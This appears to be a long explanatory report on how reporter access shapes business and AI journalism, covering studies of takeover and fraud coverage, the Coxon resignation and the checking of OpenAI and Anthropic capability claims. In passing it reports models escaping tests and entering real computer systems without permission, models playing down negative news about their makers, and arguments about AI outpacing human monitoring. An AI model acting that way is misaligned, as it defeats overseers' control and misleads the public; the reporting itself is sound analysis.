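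On the day the *Journal* published its article and the day after, the shares of buyers covered by tied reporters did 1.6 percentage points better than those of other buyers. Between the second and fortieth trading days they did 2.5 points worse, and over the whole period Xu found no clear difference between the two groups. The early gain appeared for front-page articles but not for those inside the paper, which suggests that investors were reacting more to an article's prominence than to its news.

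This is the best evidence that the more favourable articles misled people, but it is weaker than the comparison of wording. Each deal has only one share price for the buyer, so Xu had to compare different deals and adjust for their known differences. Deals covered by reporters with company ties also attracted more competing bids, and the buyers were more likely to raise their offers. Xu suggests that the favourable coverage may have encouraged this. But a buyer in a bidding war tends to pay more, and its shares could fall for that reason even if the original article was fair.

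The same reporters wrote a little more vaguely, using slightly fewer numbers and about one more hedging word, such as "may" or "could", per thousand words. Xu treats this as a way to obscure a bad deal, but "may" is often the right word for a merger that nobody can yet judge. The reporters also quoted the buyer's chief executive about one extra time for every seven articles. This is the study's closest thing to direct evidence of access, but quotations can also come from press releases.

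Kinder coverage is harder to defend as more accurate when the news is accounting fraud, because it is hard to see how private knowledge of a company would make its fraud less bad. Xu examined 378 articles about companies that American regulators had investigated for fraud. On average, 5% of the words in them were negative. The share was 0.786 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 16%, when the reporter had a working relationship with the company. This comparison is looser than the one for takeovers because the articles are about the same company but are not matched to the same day's news.

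Xu also followed 555 reporters' careers. Those with ties to companies were 13 percentage points more likely to leave journalism later and 11 points more likely to take a job in another industry. Xu doesn't claim that the ties caused these moves, but the pattern suggests that a reporter may go easy on a company in the hope of working in its industry. The argument about access tends to overlook this motive, and an editor's promise to stand by reporters who lose interviews doesn't address it.

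### What companies do after a critical story

Xu's data come from published articles, so they can't show how companies treat the reporters who write them. Call and colleagues help fill this gap with a survey of reporters and 18 follow-up interviews. Reporters rely on companies for more than private calls with management. According to LeCompte, 75% said they were very likely to deal with a company's media relations staff when covering it, but only 49% were very likely to use its annual or quarterly filings.

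Roush (2018), in *Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate*, summarised the findings by writing that journalists "are often cut off when they write negative stories". That is a bit strong, since only 22% thought they were very likely to lose access. But the threat can affect coverage without being very likely. In the starting case of the simple model of softening, going easy is the better choice once the chance of being cut off is above 28% (5 points gained ÷ 18 points of future access). Presumably the 22%, and some of those who chose a milder answer, put the chance higher than that.

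More than 70% of the respondents worked at eight large news organisations, among them Bloomberg, Reuters and the *New York Times*. Companies need these outlets more than they need small trade sites, so reporters at smaller outlets may well face a greater risk.

The survey also shows why some reporters don't give in. Some 83% of respondents said that holding companies accountable was a very important motive, and journalists told the researchers that negative articles have more impact than their other work. In the model's terms, the gain from a critical story is often large.

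Of all the research on business news, *Avoiding Bad Press* comes closest to testing the argument about access itself. It combines a large survey on relations between chief executives and journalists with data on coverage. It found that chief executives tried to ingratiate themselves with journalists after announcing low earnings, and that the journalists then wrote more positively about their companies. After negative reports, chief executives limited or cut off contact with the journalist responsible, which deterred other journalists from writing negatively about the company.

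Xu's 37% could overstate the effect of access, because it includes the effect of familiarity, or understate it, because it leaves out the caution that all reporters share. If a company stopped talking to one reporter and everyone else on the beat became more careful, including people who had written about the company only once, tied and untied reporters would both soften their articles. A comparison between the two groups would miss the softening they had in common.

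### When access makes articles more informative

Levy's argument that reporters learn more from the inside also has some statistical support. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Hidden Face of the Media*, Li (2015) examined which reporters' articles did most to predict a company's next earnings. Li started with 296,497 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1995 to 2012 and narrowed them to 132,107, written by 1,404 reporters whose backgrounds could be traced.

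One of Li's measures was the share of negative words, as in Xu's study. Li preferred another, which scores how much an article differs from the last ten that the *Journal* ran about the same company. To compare two articles, Li listed the distinct words in each, leaving out common ones such as "the", and calculated

similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in the first list × words in the second list).

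If each list has 200 words and 50 appear in both, the similarity is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, and the difference score is 0.75, which is about typical in Li's data. A high score suggests that the article contains something new. Li then tested whether high-scoring articles tended to come before bigger earnings surprises, positive or negative.

The articles did predict earnings, and the link was stronger when the author was an experienced reporter or a columnist. This is a little puzzling, because only 7% of the reporters whose education Li could trace had studied economics or business. Their sources seem to explain part of it. Experienced reporters and columnists were more likely to quote executives, fund managers and outside experts first hand, and articles with such quotations predicted earnings better. Quoting stock analysts didn't help predict anything the analysts' own forecasts had missed.

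These findings favour access. But Li also found that experienced reporters' articles had no detectable advantage in predicting earnings when the reporters had followed one company for at least two years and written more than ten articles about it. The same was true of reporters who had written more than ten articles about a company and got more than half of their first-hand information from its management. Each group wrote a little over a fifth of the articles.

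Li concludes that contact with insiders helps only reporters who stay independent. Another possible explanation is that reporters usually write more than ten articles only about large companies, which dozens of analysts may already follow, leaving reporters less to add. Li adjusts for the effect of company size on earnings surprises, but doesn't test whether an article's value also depends on size.

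Li and Xu disagree less than they appear to. Most of Xu's tied reporters had written more than five stories about the buyer in a single year, so they resemble the group in which Li found no advantage. Together, the studies suggest that a reporter gains from talking to executives as one source among several, but that the gain shrinks or disappears when the reporter writes about the same company all the time or hears mostly from its managers.

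Chinese data support the idea that other sources of information matter. In *Social connections between media and firm executives and the properties of media*, Ru, Xue and colleagues (2020) analysed about two million articles published between 2005 and 2016. They looked for companies whose chairman or chief executive came from the same school or home town as the head or chief editor of a news outlet. Outlets with such a tie covered the company more often and more favourably, but their articles moved its share price less, which the researchers take to mean that the articles contained less information. The favourable tone and the lack of information were both less pronounced for large companies and for those that many analysts followed. The ties were between bosses, not between reporters and their sources, and the researchers chose China partly because they expected personal connections to have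 stronger effects there.

### What a study of AI reporters would need

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of reporters who cover AI companies. Part of Xu's method would carry over easily. Several outlets write about the same model launch within hours of each other, so a researcher could compare their articles, as Xu did with articles about the same takeover.

Xu's definition of a tie wouldn't work for AI reporting. Reporters at the *Journal* wrote an average of 1.8 articles a year about any company they covered, and an AI reporter might write that many about OpenAI in a week. Almost every specialist would count as having a working relationship with every large AI company, leaving almost nobody to compare them with. A researcher would instead have to record who got an interview, a briefing under embargo or early use of a model. Interviews are usually evident from the published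 article, but embargoed briefings and early access often aren't, so the researcher would have to ask the reporters about them or persuade the companies to hand over their invitation lists.

Counting negative words wouldn't work well either. In machine learning, "loss" is the quantity that training tries to reduce, so a technical article about a successful model could be scored as negative. It would be better to list the important facts every reporter had that day, such as the worst result in the system card or a difference in test setup between two rival models, and see which articles included them. The researcher could also check whether each article attributed the company's claims to the company. Months later, results from outside tests could show whether the more favourable articles had been right, as the share price did for Xu.

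Using a language model to score thousands of articles about AI companies is risky, because the model may favor the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some models played down stories about their makers, though this was detectable only in large statistical tests. A study of AI coverage should therefore use human readers, or at least models from several companies, and check that they agree.

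Money could also distort the comparison. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites licensing deals between *Time* and both OpenAI and Perplexity, between Vox Media and OpenAI, and between the *New York Times* and Amazon. If *Time* covered OpenAI more favourably than the *New York Times* did, the reason might be access, the licensing deal, or the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing reporters at the same outlet, some with access to the company and some without.

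Another method is to follow reporters who change jobs. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) uses such moves to separate the political slant of individual journalists from that of their outlets, and estimates that the journalists account for about 10% of the variation. A study of AI coverage could follow people who move from an outlet that gets regular interviews to one that doesn't. But journalists choose where to work, and the researchers acknowledge that their method needs strong assumptions about those choices. The method also attributes colleagues' influence on one another to the outlet. If a whole newsroom became cautious after a company cut off one of its reporters, the method would count that caution as the outlet's own slant.

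An experiment would avoid these problems but create a different one. Suppose that 40 reporters ask for early access to a model and the company picks ten at random. Any difference between the two groups' articles would be due to the early access. But reporters who know the selection is random also know that a favorable article won't improve their chances next time. The experiment would measure how early access affects a reporter's understanding and outlook, but it would remove the fear of losing access, which worries critics most.

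There are also far fewer model launches than takeovers. If articles about AI varied as much as Xu's did, a study of 60 launches with two articles each would have a standard error of about 0.22 points. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error, so they could detect Xu's main estimate of 0.514 but not the smaller job-move estimate of 0.189. Using ten outlets for each launch would reduce the standard error to about 0.07, which is small enough to detect both.

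None of this would find the stories that reporters decided not to write. Durante and colleagues' study of newspapers and their lenders suggests a partial solution. A researcher could collect bad results that several AI companies had published about their own models, and test whether outlets with good access to one company were less likely to report its bad results than its rivals'. This test would catch only omissions of public facts.

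## Whether coverage of AI favours the companies

Without a study of AI reporters' access, the closest evidence is research on AI coverage as a whole. If access makes reporters less critical of companies, that coverage should favour the companies, but critics disagree about whether it is biased for or against them.

Some critics say that reporters repeat company promotion. Bode, for example, mocked stories that only relayed what a chief executive said. Some executives, however, say the press is hostile to them. In the autumn of 2026, several writers also complained that reporters spread frightening predictions that advertise the technology. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can help to sell AI by making it sound extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive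 Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who give these warnings are really telling society how important their work is and how much money it needs. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, makes a similar point about the industry's desire for investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, worries more that the predictions draw attention away from issues such as data centres and the use of AI in war.

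One story can justify all of these complaints. If a company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, a reporter who repeats the announcement has copied the company's promotion, given the industry an alarming headline and made the model sound powerful.

The argument that AI warnings are a sales pitch is strongest for chief executives who are raising money. Their motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make their warnings false. Warnings can also prompt proposals that would hurt the industry, which would be an odd result for marketing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and the next day Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

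### What researchers have counted

In 2018, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with an industry product, announcement or initiative, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures support the complaint that coverage promotes the companies, but a story about a new product can still criticise it, and frequent launches give reporters more occasions to write about companies than about academics. The three researchers later interviewed British technology journalists, who had to balance criticism of the industry against product reviews and traffic targets. Product reviews do involve access, since reviewers often need early copies from the company. Traffic targets, however, would push reporters towards popular stories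 whether or not they relied on companies for access.

That research came before ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months either side of the chatbot's launch in November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. Software labelled the kind of situation each of 49,120 sentences described. For example, it labelled a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images as a "Warning", with "artists" as the speaker. The researchers compared how often the labels appeared before and after the launch, then read samples of the sentences about danger and about humanlike AI.

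Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, and AI became more closely associated with dangers and risks. Most earlier studies had found coverage positive overall, so the complaint that it is promotional may be truer of the 2010s than of the years since.

Experts and political leaders also became more prominent, but this may not have made coverage more independent, because many AI experts work for AI companies. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study of the experts who appeared in 30 years of American and British news about AI. It found that the ten most-cited scholars got 70% of the attention and that the press favoured experts from industry over academics. Another study covered 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, and one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. With so few reporters and experts involved, a handful of relationships between them could shape much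 of what the public reads.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the best test of the complaint about hostility because it compares coverage between regions. It covers 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It also includes 4,000 comparison articles that turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified each article as positive, neutral or negative and summarised its moral in a sentence.

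Piper and Pearman estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. An AI executive in San Francisco who complains about negative coverage therefore has a point. But for the comparison articles from the same North American outlets, the figure was 40.8%, so these outlets were gentler on AI than on other subjects. (The comparison articles aren't a fair sample of all news, because the search only found articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and some turned up because of names like Air India.)

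North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, for example about risk or regulation. Among articles with the same sentiment, the gap was 5.0 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra caution is part of a wider habit of negative reporting. They may be right, but an article may be negative because its writer is worried about AI, in which case adjusting for sentiment would remove part of what they were trying to measure.

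A larger problem is that coverage can be negative about AI without being negative about AI companies. A story about a fake video of a politician is bad news about the technology, but it may not cover how OpenAI behaves. In North American coverage, stories involving politics were the most negative, while those involving healthcare, semiconductors or finance were more positive. But "greed" and "exploitation" were unusually common in the morals of North American stories, and those words do sound like criticism of businesses.

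The two models that scored the articles came from companies the articles were about. Human raters judged 96% of the keywords GPT-4o drew from the morals, and 82% of Gemini's, to be at least moderately relevant, but the two models' lists of common keywords overlapped only modestly.

| Study | Articles | Period | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Six British outlets | Eight months of 2018 | Nearly 60% dealt with industry products or announcements; a third of sources came from industry |
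| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 from 18 free news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Ten times as much coverage after ChatGPT, and more about danger |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 about AI and 4,000 others, from 12 outlets | January 2022 to September 2024 | North American outlets more negative about AI than outlets elsewhere, but less negative about AI than about other subjects |

### Tone, sources and checking

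None of these figures measures whether reporters checked what they printed. Researchers can measure tone and choice of sources from an article's text, but to measure checking they have to find out what the reporter did before publishing, such as asking for test records or calling someone who was in the room.

Coverage can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the summer of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had escaped during tests and got into real computer systems without permission. A study of tone would probably count stories about this as negative, but the news came from the companies. The owners of the affected systems could confirm that someone had broken in, but only the developer had full records of what its model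 had been told to do and how it got out, so a reporter could write a very alarming article and still take the company's word for nearly everything in it.

A count of negative words, like the one Xu used for takeovers, could miss much of the harm that access does to AI coverage. A reporter who depends on OpenAI might write very negatively about its models without ever asking to see the evidence. A favourable article can also be carefully checked, if outside testers have confirmed that a model does what its maker promised.

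### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to the Associated Press, he said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

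Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

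The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*) and published a plan to keep building.

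### The argument behind the warning

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind such warnings and disputes it. According to that reasoning, AI is improving quickly, much of the research that improves it already depends on AI tools, and those tools are better than people in some fields, such as mathematics. The conclusion is that AI will do more and more of this research until it surpasses people in every field that matters, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Those who expect this think progress could become so fast that people could no longer monitor the technology.

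It becomes a reason to fear extinction when combined with what Hubinger said about alignment. If companies build systems that can, in Coxon's words, "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources" before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what people intend, people might be unable to stop a system that pursued something harmful. The system wouldn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that stops alone leaves the lead to one that may be less careful. The argument doesn't show that extinction is certain, and Hubinger's estimate is compatible with an almost 90% chance that it won't happen in the next ten years.

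Lambert thinks this account understates how much AI development still depends on people and organisations, for example to decide how to allocate resources. AI's abilities are very uneven, so Lambert expects AI agents to help with research without removing the basic limits of language models. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes biological risks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously.

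METR's estimate that internal models were roughly doubling the pace of Anthropic's AI progress supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. The two sides disagree about whether each improvement would make the next come faster, which the estimate alone can't settle.

### What reporters did with the claims

The Associated Press published its story within a day. It asked Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI for comment, but none had replied by publication. The story attributed Coxon's claims to him, mentioned the summer's break-outs and noted that two current Anthropic employees had agreed with him. It also noted that both companies were preparing to go public. It reported that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that Coxon denied his was a "marketing stunt".

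The story covered a lot for a quick piece, but it didn't name the sceptics. The outsiders it quoted were Sanders and the UN's human rights chief, and it included no independent researcher's assessment of whether the prediction was plausible.

The AI sceptic Gary Marcus thought reporters too rarely separated what Coxon could know from what he was guessing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed extinction by 2030 but valued Coxon's posts because they showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

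| Coxon's claim | What could test it | What came out in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| He spent three years at the two companies | Employers and colleagues | Marcus gave the same total, mostly at OpenAI |
| Some people building AI think it could end human life | Other employees | Hubinger said that he thought so too |
| The companies put the race ahead of safety | Internal decisions, test records and former employees | Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence |
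| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Repeated outside tests | Reporters could point to the summer's break-outs, which the companies had announced |
| AI could end human life by 2030 | No direct test, only arguments and forecasts | Hubinger's personal estimate, and objections from Lambert and Marcus |

Accountability reporters could have made the most use of the claim about the race. Hubinger's statement is relevant to it, but a company can lack a plan without having rushed anything. A reporter could have asked Coxon which tests the companies had cut short, then looked for colleagues and documents to confirm the answer, as Hudson and Reckard did with Ameriquest.

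The claim about extinction made better headlines. In the headline of *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits*, a story on the news site Mediaite, Durante (2026) had Coxon warning that AI "will kill us all" within a decade. The Associated Press presented him as reporting what some developers believed could happen. Another small change in wording made a deadline about six years earlier. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo summarised this as "this decade".

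### The dispute over the coverage

Lambert says Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and calls this normal practice. A company's critics can therefore offer access as well. A reporter with an exclusive from a whistleblower has some reason to avoid questions that might drive the whistleblower to another newspaper. There is no sign that the *Journal* held back, and the pressure is probably weaker than it is with a company, because a person resigns only once, while reporters will want access to the company again when it launches another model in a few months.

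Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI for years before he joined either company, and that a network of people who shared his fears helped to publicise his resignation. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Goertzel says most outlets missed this and described a programmer who became alarmed by his own work, though he accepts that Coxon was sincere. Lambert agrees that the publicity looked like a coordinated campaign, partly because another prominent critic of the AI companies appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, but sees opportunism rather than conspiracy.

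If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the companies, because someone who was already frightened when he joined may have seen nothing new there. When his fear began has no bearing on whether the companies are rushing their safety work.

Some of Coxon's critics were careless with facts themselves. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put it at four months. Neither figure includes his time at OpenAI, where Marcus says Coxon had worked for more than two years. Marcus also complained of lies about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic, and thought they might have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

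In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) makes a more serious mistake by attacking the idea that software will soon gain "full human-level awareness". Neither the Associated Press nor Stanciuc reports that Coxon said this, and his argument doesn't depend on it. Bode is more justified in complaining that reporters spent a week on a prediction without explaining how little direct evidence supported it, and that they neglected weak regulation. Bode also criticises the *New York Times* for presenting the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything".

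Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. That may be true of their forecasts, since people whose colleagues expect superintelligence could easily overrate its chances. Lambert, who defends Coxon's good faith, says much the same about employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic. But Hubinger knows much more than an outsider does about whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence. Reporters could reasonably quote employees about their own company and ask outsiders for a second opinion on forecasts.

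Some journalists did challenge Coxon or look for other views. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, published in *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. Talking Points Memo referred readers to an informed sceptic in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. But two weeks after the resignation, Linehan (2026) still thought the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers" (*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*).

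Coverage of the resignation was unflattering to Anthropic. Reporters didn't need the company's favour to get the most damaging detail, because Hubinger had posted publicly on X that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. To learn what the company was doing about that, a reporter would need internal documents or employees willing to describe the work.

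## Who checked the companies' claims, and how

Three capability claims from 2026 and two episodes about OpenAI's conduct on safety are documented well enough to show who tested the company's claim and what they needed from the company to do it. These five cases can't show how often the press fails, because people mostly remember claims that someone has confirmed or refuted. Two of the five also come from mathematics, where claims are unusually easy to check.

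### OpenAI's mathematics

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results produced by AI. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each one solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. On September 8, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered the results that OpenAI credited to its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The story opened with the words "OpenAI says", and a reporter on deadline could hardly have vouched for more than the fact that OpenAI had made the claim.

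Two weeks later, OpenAI made much bigger claims in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It announced that a newer model, which it had started training on August 28, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said the model had also solved more than 100 other open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians.

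The first serious objections were about credit rather than correctness. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians complained about how OpenAI had presented the novelty of the summer results and how much they owed to earlier work. One of them, Francesco Fournier-Facio, said that OpenAI now takes part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, meets the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

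An AI can get far more credit than it deserves for a correct proof. If three mathematicians spend ten years reducing a problem to one short step and an AI supplies that step, the headline "AI solves decades-old problem" would be true, but the mathematicians would have done most of the work. Only someone who knows the earlier papers well would notice this, and for a narrow problem that may be a few dozen people. They can compare OpenAI's paper with the older ones on their own, but they would need the company's help to find out whether the model picked up an idea from a particular paper in its training data, because only OpenAI has that data and the records of the run.

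The dispute soon became part of a wider argument about hype. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, both well-known critics of the AI industry, complain in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese edition of a column for *MIT Technology Review*, that reporters covered a summer of AI announcements breathlessly and often copied the companies' habit of describing software as if it were a person. According to their account, as summarized in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), mathematicians who were impressed at first later decided that the Astra results were less new than they had seemed, and some accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, also said in a statement that someone's work may have been improperly borrowed and credited.

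Gebru and Bender are right that a press release can't establish that a result is new. Their further suggestion that such claims tend to weaken under expert review hasn't held up. Two months after the column appeared, Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and experts who reviewed the claim confirmed it.

The column also cites a joint statement by hundreds of mathematicians. This is probably the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and the Fields medalist Peter Scholze signed. The Next Web quotes its advice to policymakers, "Don't believe the hype", and its warning that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That is a good reason for reporters to call a mathematician before publishing. However, the declaration is dated June 2, before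 OpenAI announced its ten results, so it does not assess them.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI published far more. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a broad range of new results from the internal model, which the company put in a public repository. The repository held 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9% of them. Nobody outside the company could have worked out that rate, and it is useful because readers who hear only about the 372 successes will get a rather different impression of the model than readers who also hear about the 3,600 or so problems on which OpenAI reported nothing.

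OpenAI had taken advice on the release from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company promised better citations in future papers, which at least partly answered the complaints from the summer. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. It didn't say in the announcement how many of the papers a person had read.

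The first stories appeared within a day. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) attributed to OpenAI the claim that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The headline was also well chosen, because OpenAI had posted hundreds of results, whatever happened to them afterwards. A headline saying it had solved 372 problems would have needed correcting almost at once.

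On October 7, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. One of the three concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, another of the great open problems. Its file name carries the date September 18, so OpenAI probably had a version of that paper for more than two weeks before releasing it and did not catch the error.

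The Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny and that the process was iterative, as with other research manuscripts. Within days, OpenAI had revised or withdrawn 17 papers, about 2.4% of the total. That is not a bad record for unrefereed mathematics, but the true share of papers with problems could be higher, because nobody could have read all 722 in that time. One specialist spending two working days on each paper would need about six years.

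A computer can do much of this reading when a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians, found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which leaves almost 400 for people to read. The broken argument was presumably in one of those, since a proof with a fatal sign error can't pass a complete check.

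The mathematicians who objected most strongly saw the quantity itself as the problem. 金融界 quotes a statement from a voluntary group of professional mathematicians, whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association. The group said that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, that releasing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power rather than scholarship, and that colleagues should stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement, though that doesn't necessarily mean he agreed with it. Little of this bears on whether the proofs are right, but if enough specialists take the group's advice, the slow half of the checking will take even longer for the remaining papers.

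Other researchers objected that the model was closed. Anyone can read the proofs, but nobody outside OpenAI can give the model the same problem and check the claim that it needed only three hours and one prompt. Readers would need to know how much time and prompting the proof took to judge how fast mathematics is about to change. OpenAI says it is working on releasing the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

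Anthropic's claim about hacking was harder to check because the company deliberately limited access to the evidence. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had made a leap in hacking ability, and restricted the model to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. According to Gebru and Bender, Anthropic claimed that the model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws.

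There is a good argument for the restriction, because publishing the details of a flaw that a model has found in a widely used program would help criminals if the program's maker hasn't fixed it yet. But the restriction also advertises the model and stops sceptics from testing it. A reporter in April could not tell from Anthropic's actions whether the company was frightened or boasting, because either motive could have led to the same restriction.

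The company cooperated with some checks. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the model against a small, weakly defended test network. The model was the first to beat that network, as the institute later noted in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This was good evidence that the model could carry out an attack, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against well-defended companies or how many unknown flaws it could find in ordinary software.

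In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), published about two months after the announcement, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, so it didn't depend on Anthropic for private access. It distinguished between finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, two skills that news stories often treat as one. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, which can take a skilled person much longer than finding it. Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but judged the practical gain in finding them unclear.

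This result means that anyone who had called the whole announcement marketing was wrong about exploitation. But Epoch couldn't confirm the claim about finding flaws, which Gebru and Bender say Anthropic made.

The number of flaws a model finds is a poor measure of its skill, because it depends on how hard people had looked before. A model that finds 50 mistakes in a neglected program may be no better than an older model that nobody had tried on it. A fair test would give several models and some human experts the same code and the same budget, but nobody could run that test on Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission. Software makers usually publish a notice when they fix a serious flaw, and often credit whoever reported it, so a reporter could have checked more slowly by collecting those notices for a few months and asking the makers how serious the flaws were.

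The general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, gave outsiders only limited help in checking the claims. Its safeguards could route a question to an older model, so an ordinary customer who tested its hacking would have learned more about the safeguards than about the model. The June review is also now old. In December the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. There is now little doubt that frontier models have strong hacking ability, whatever the right answer about Mythos was in April.

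### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and by the next day it was settled that the proof was correct. Such a claim would normally deserve great suspicion, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, wrong proofs appear every year, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

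The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

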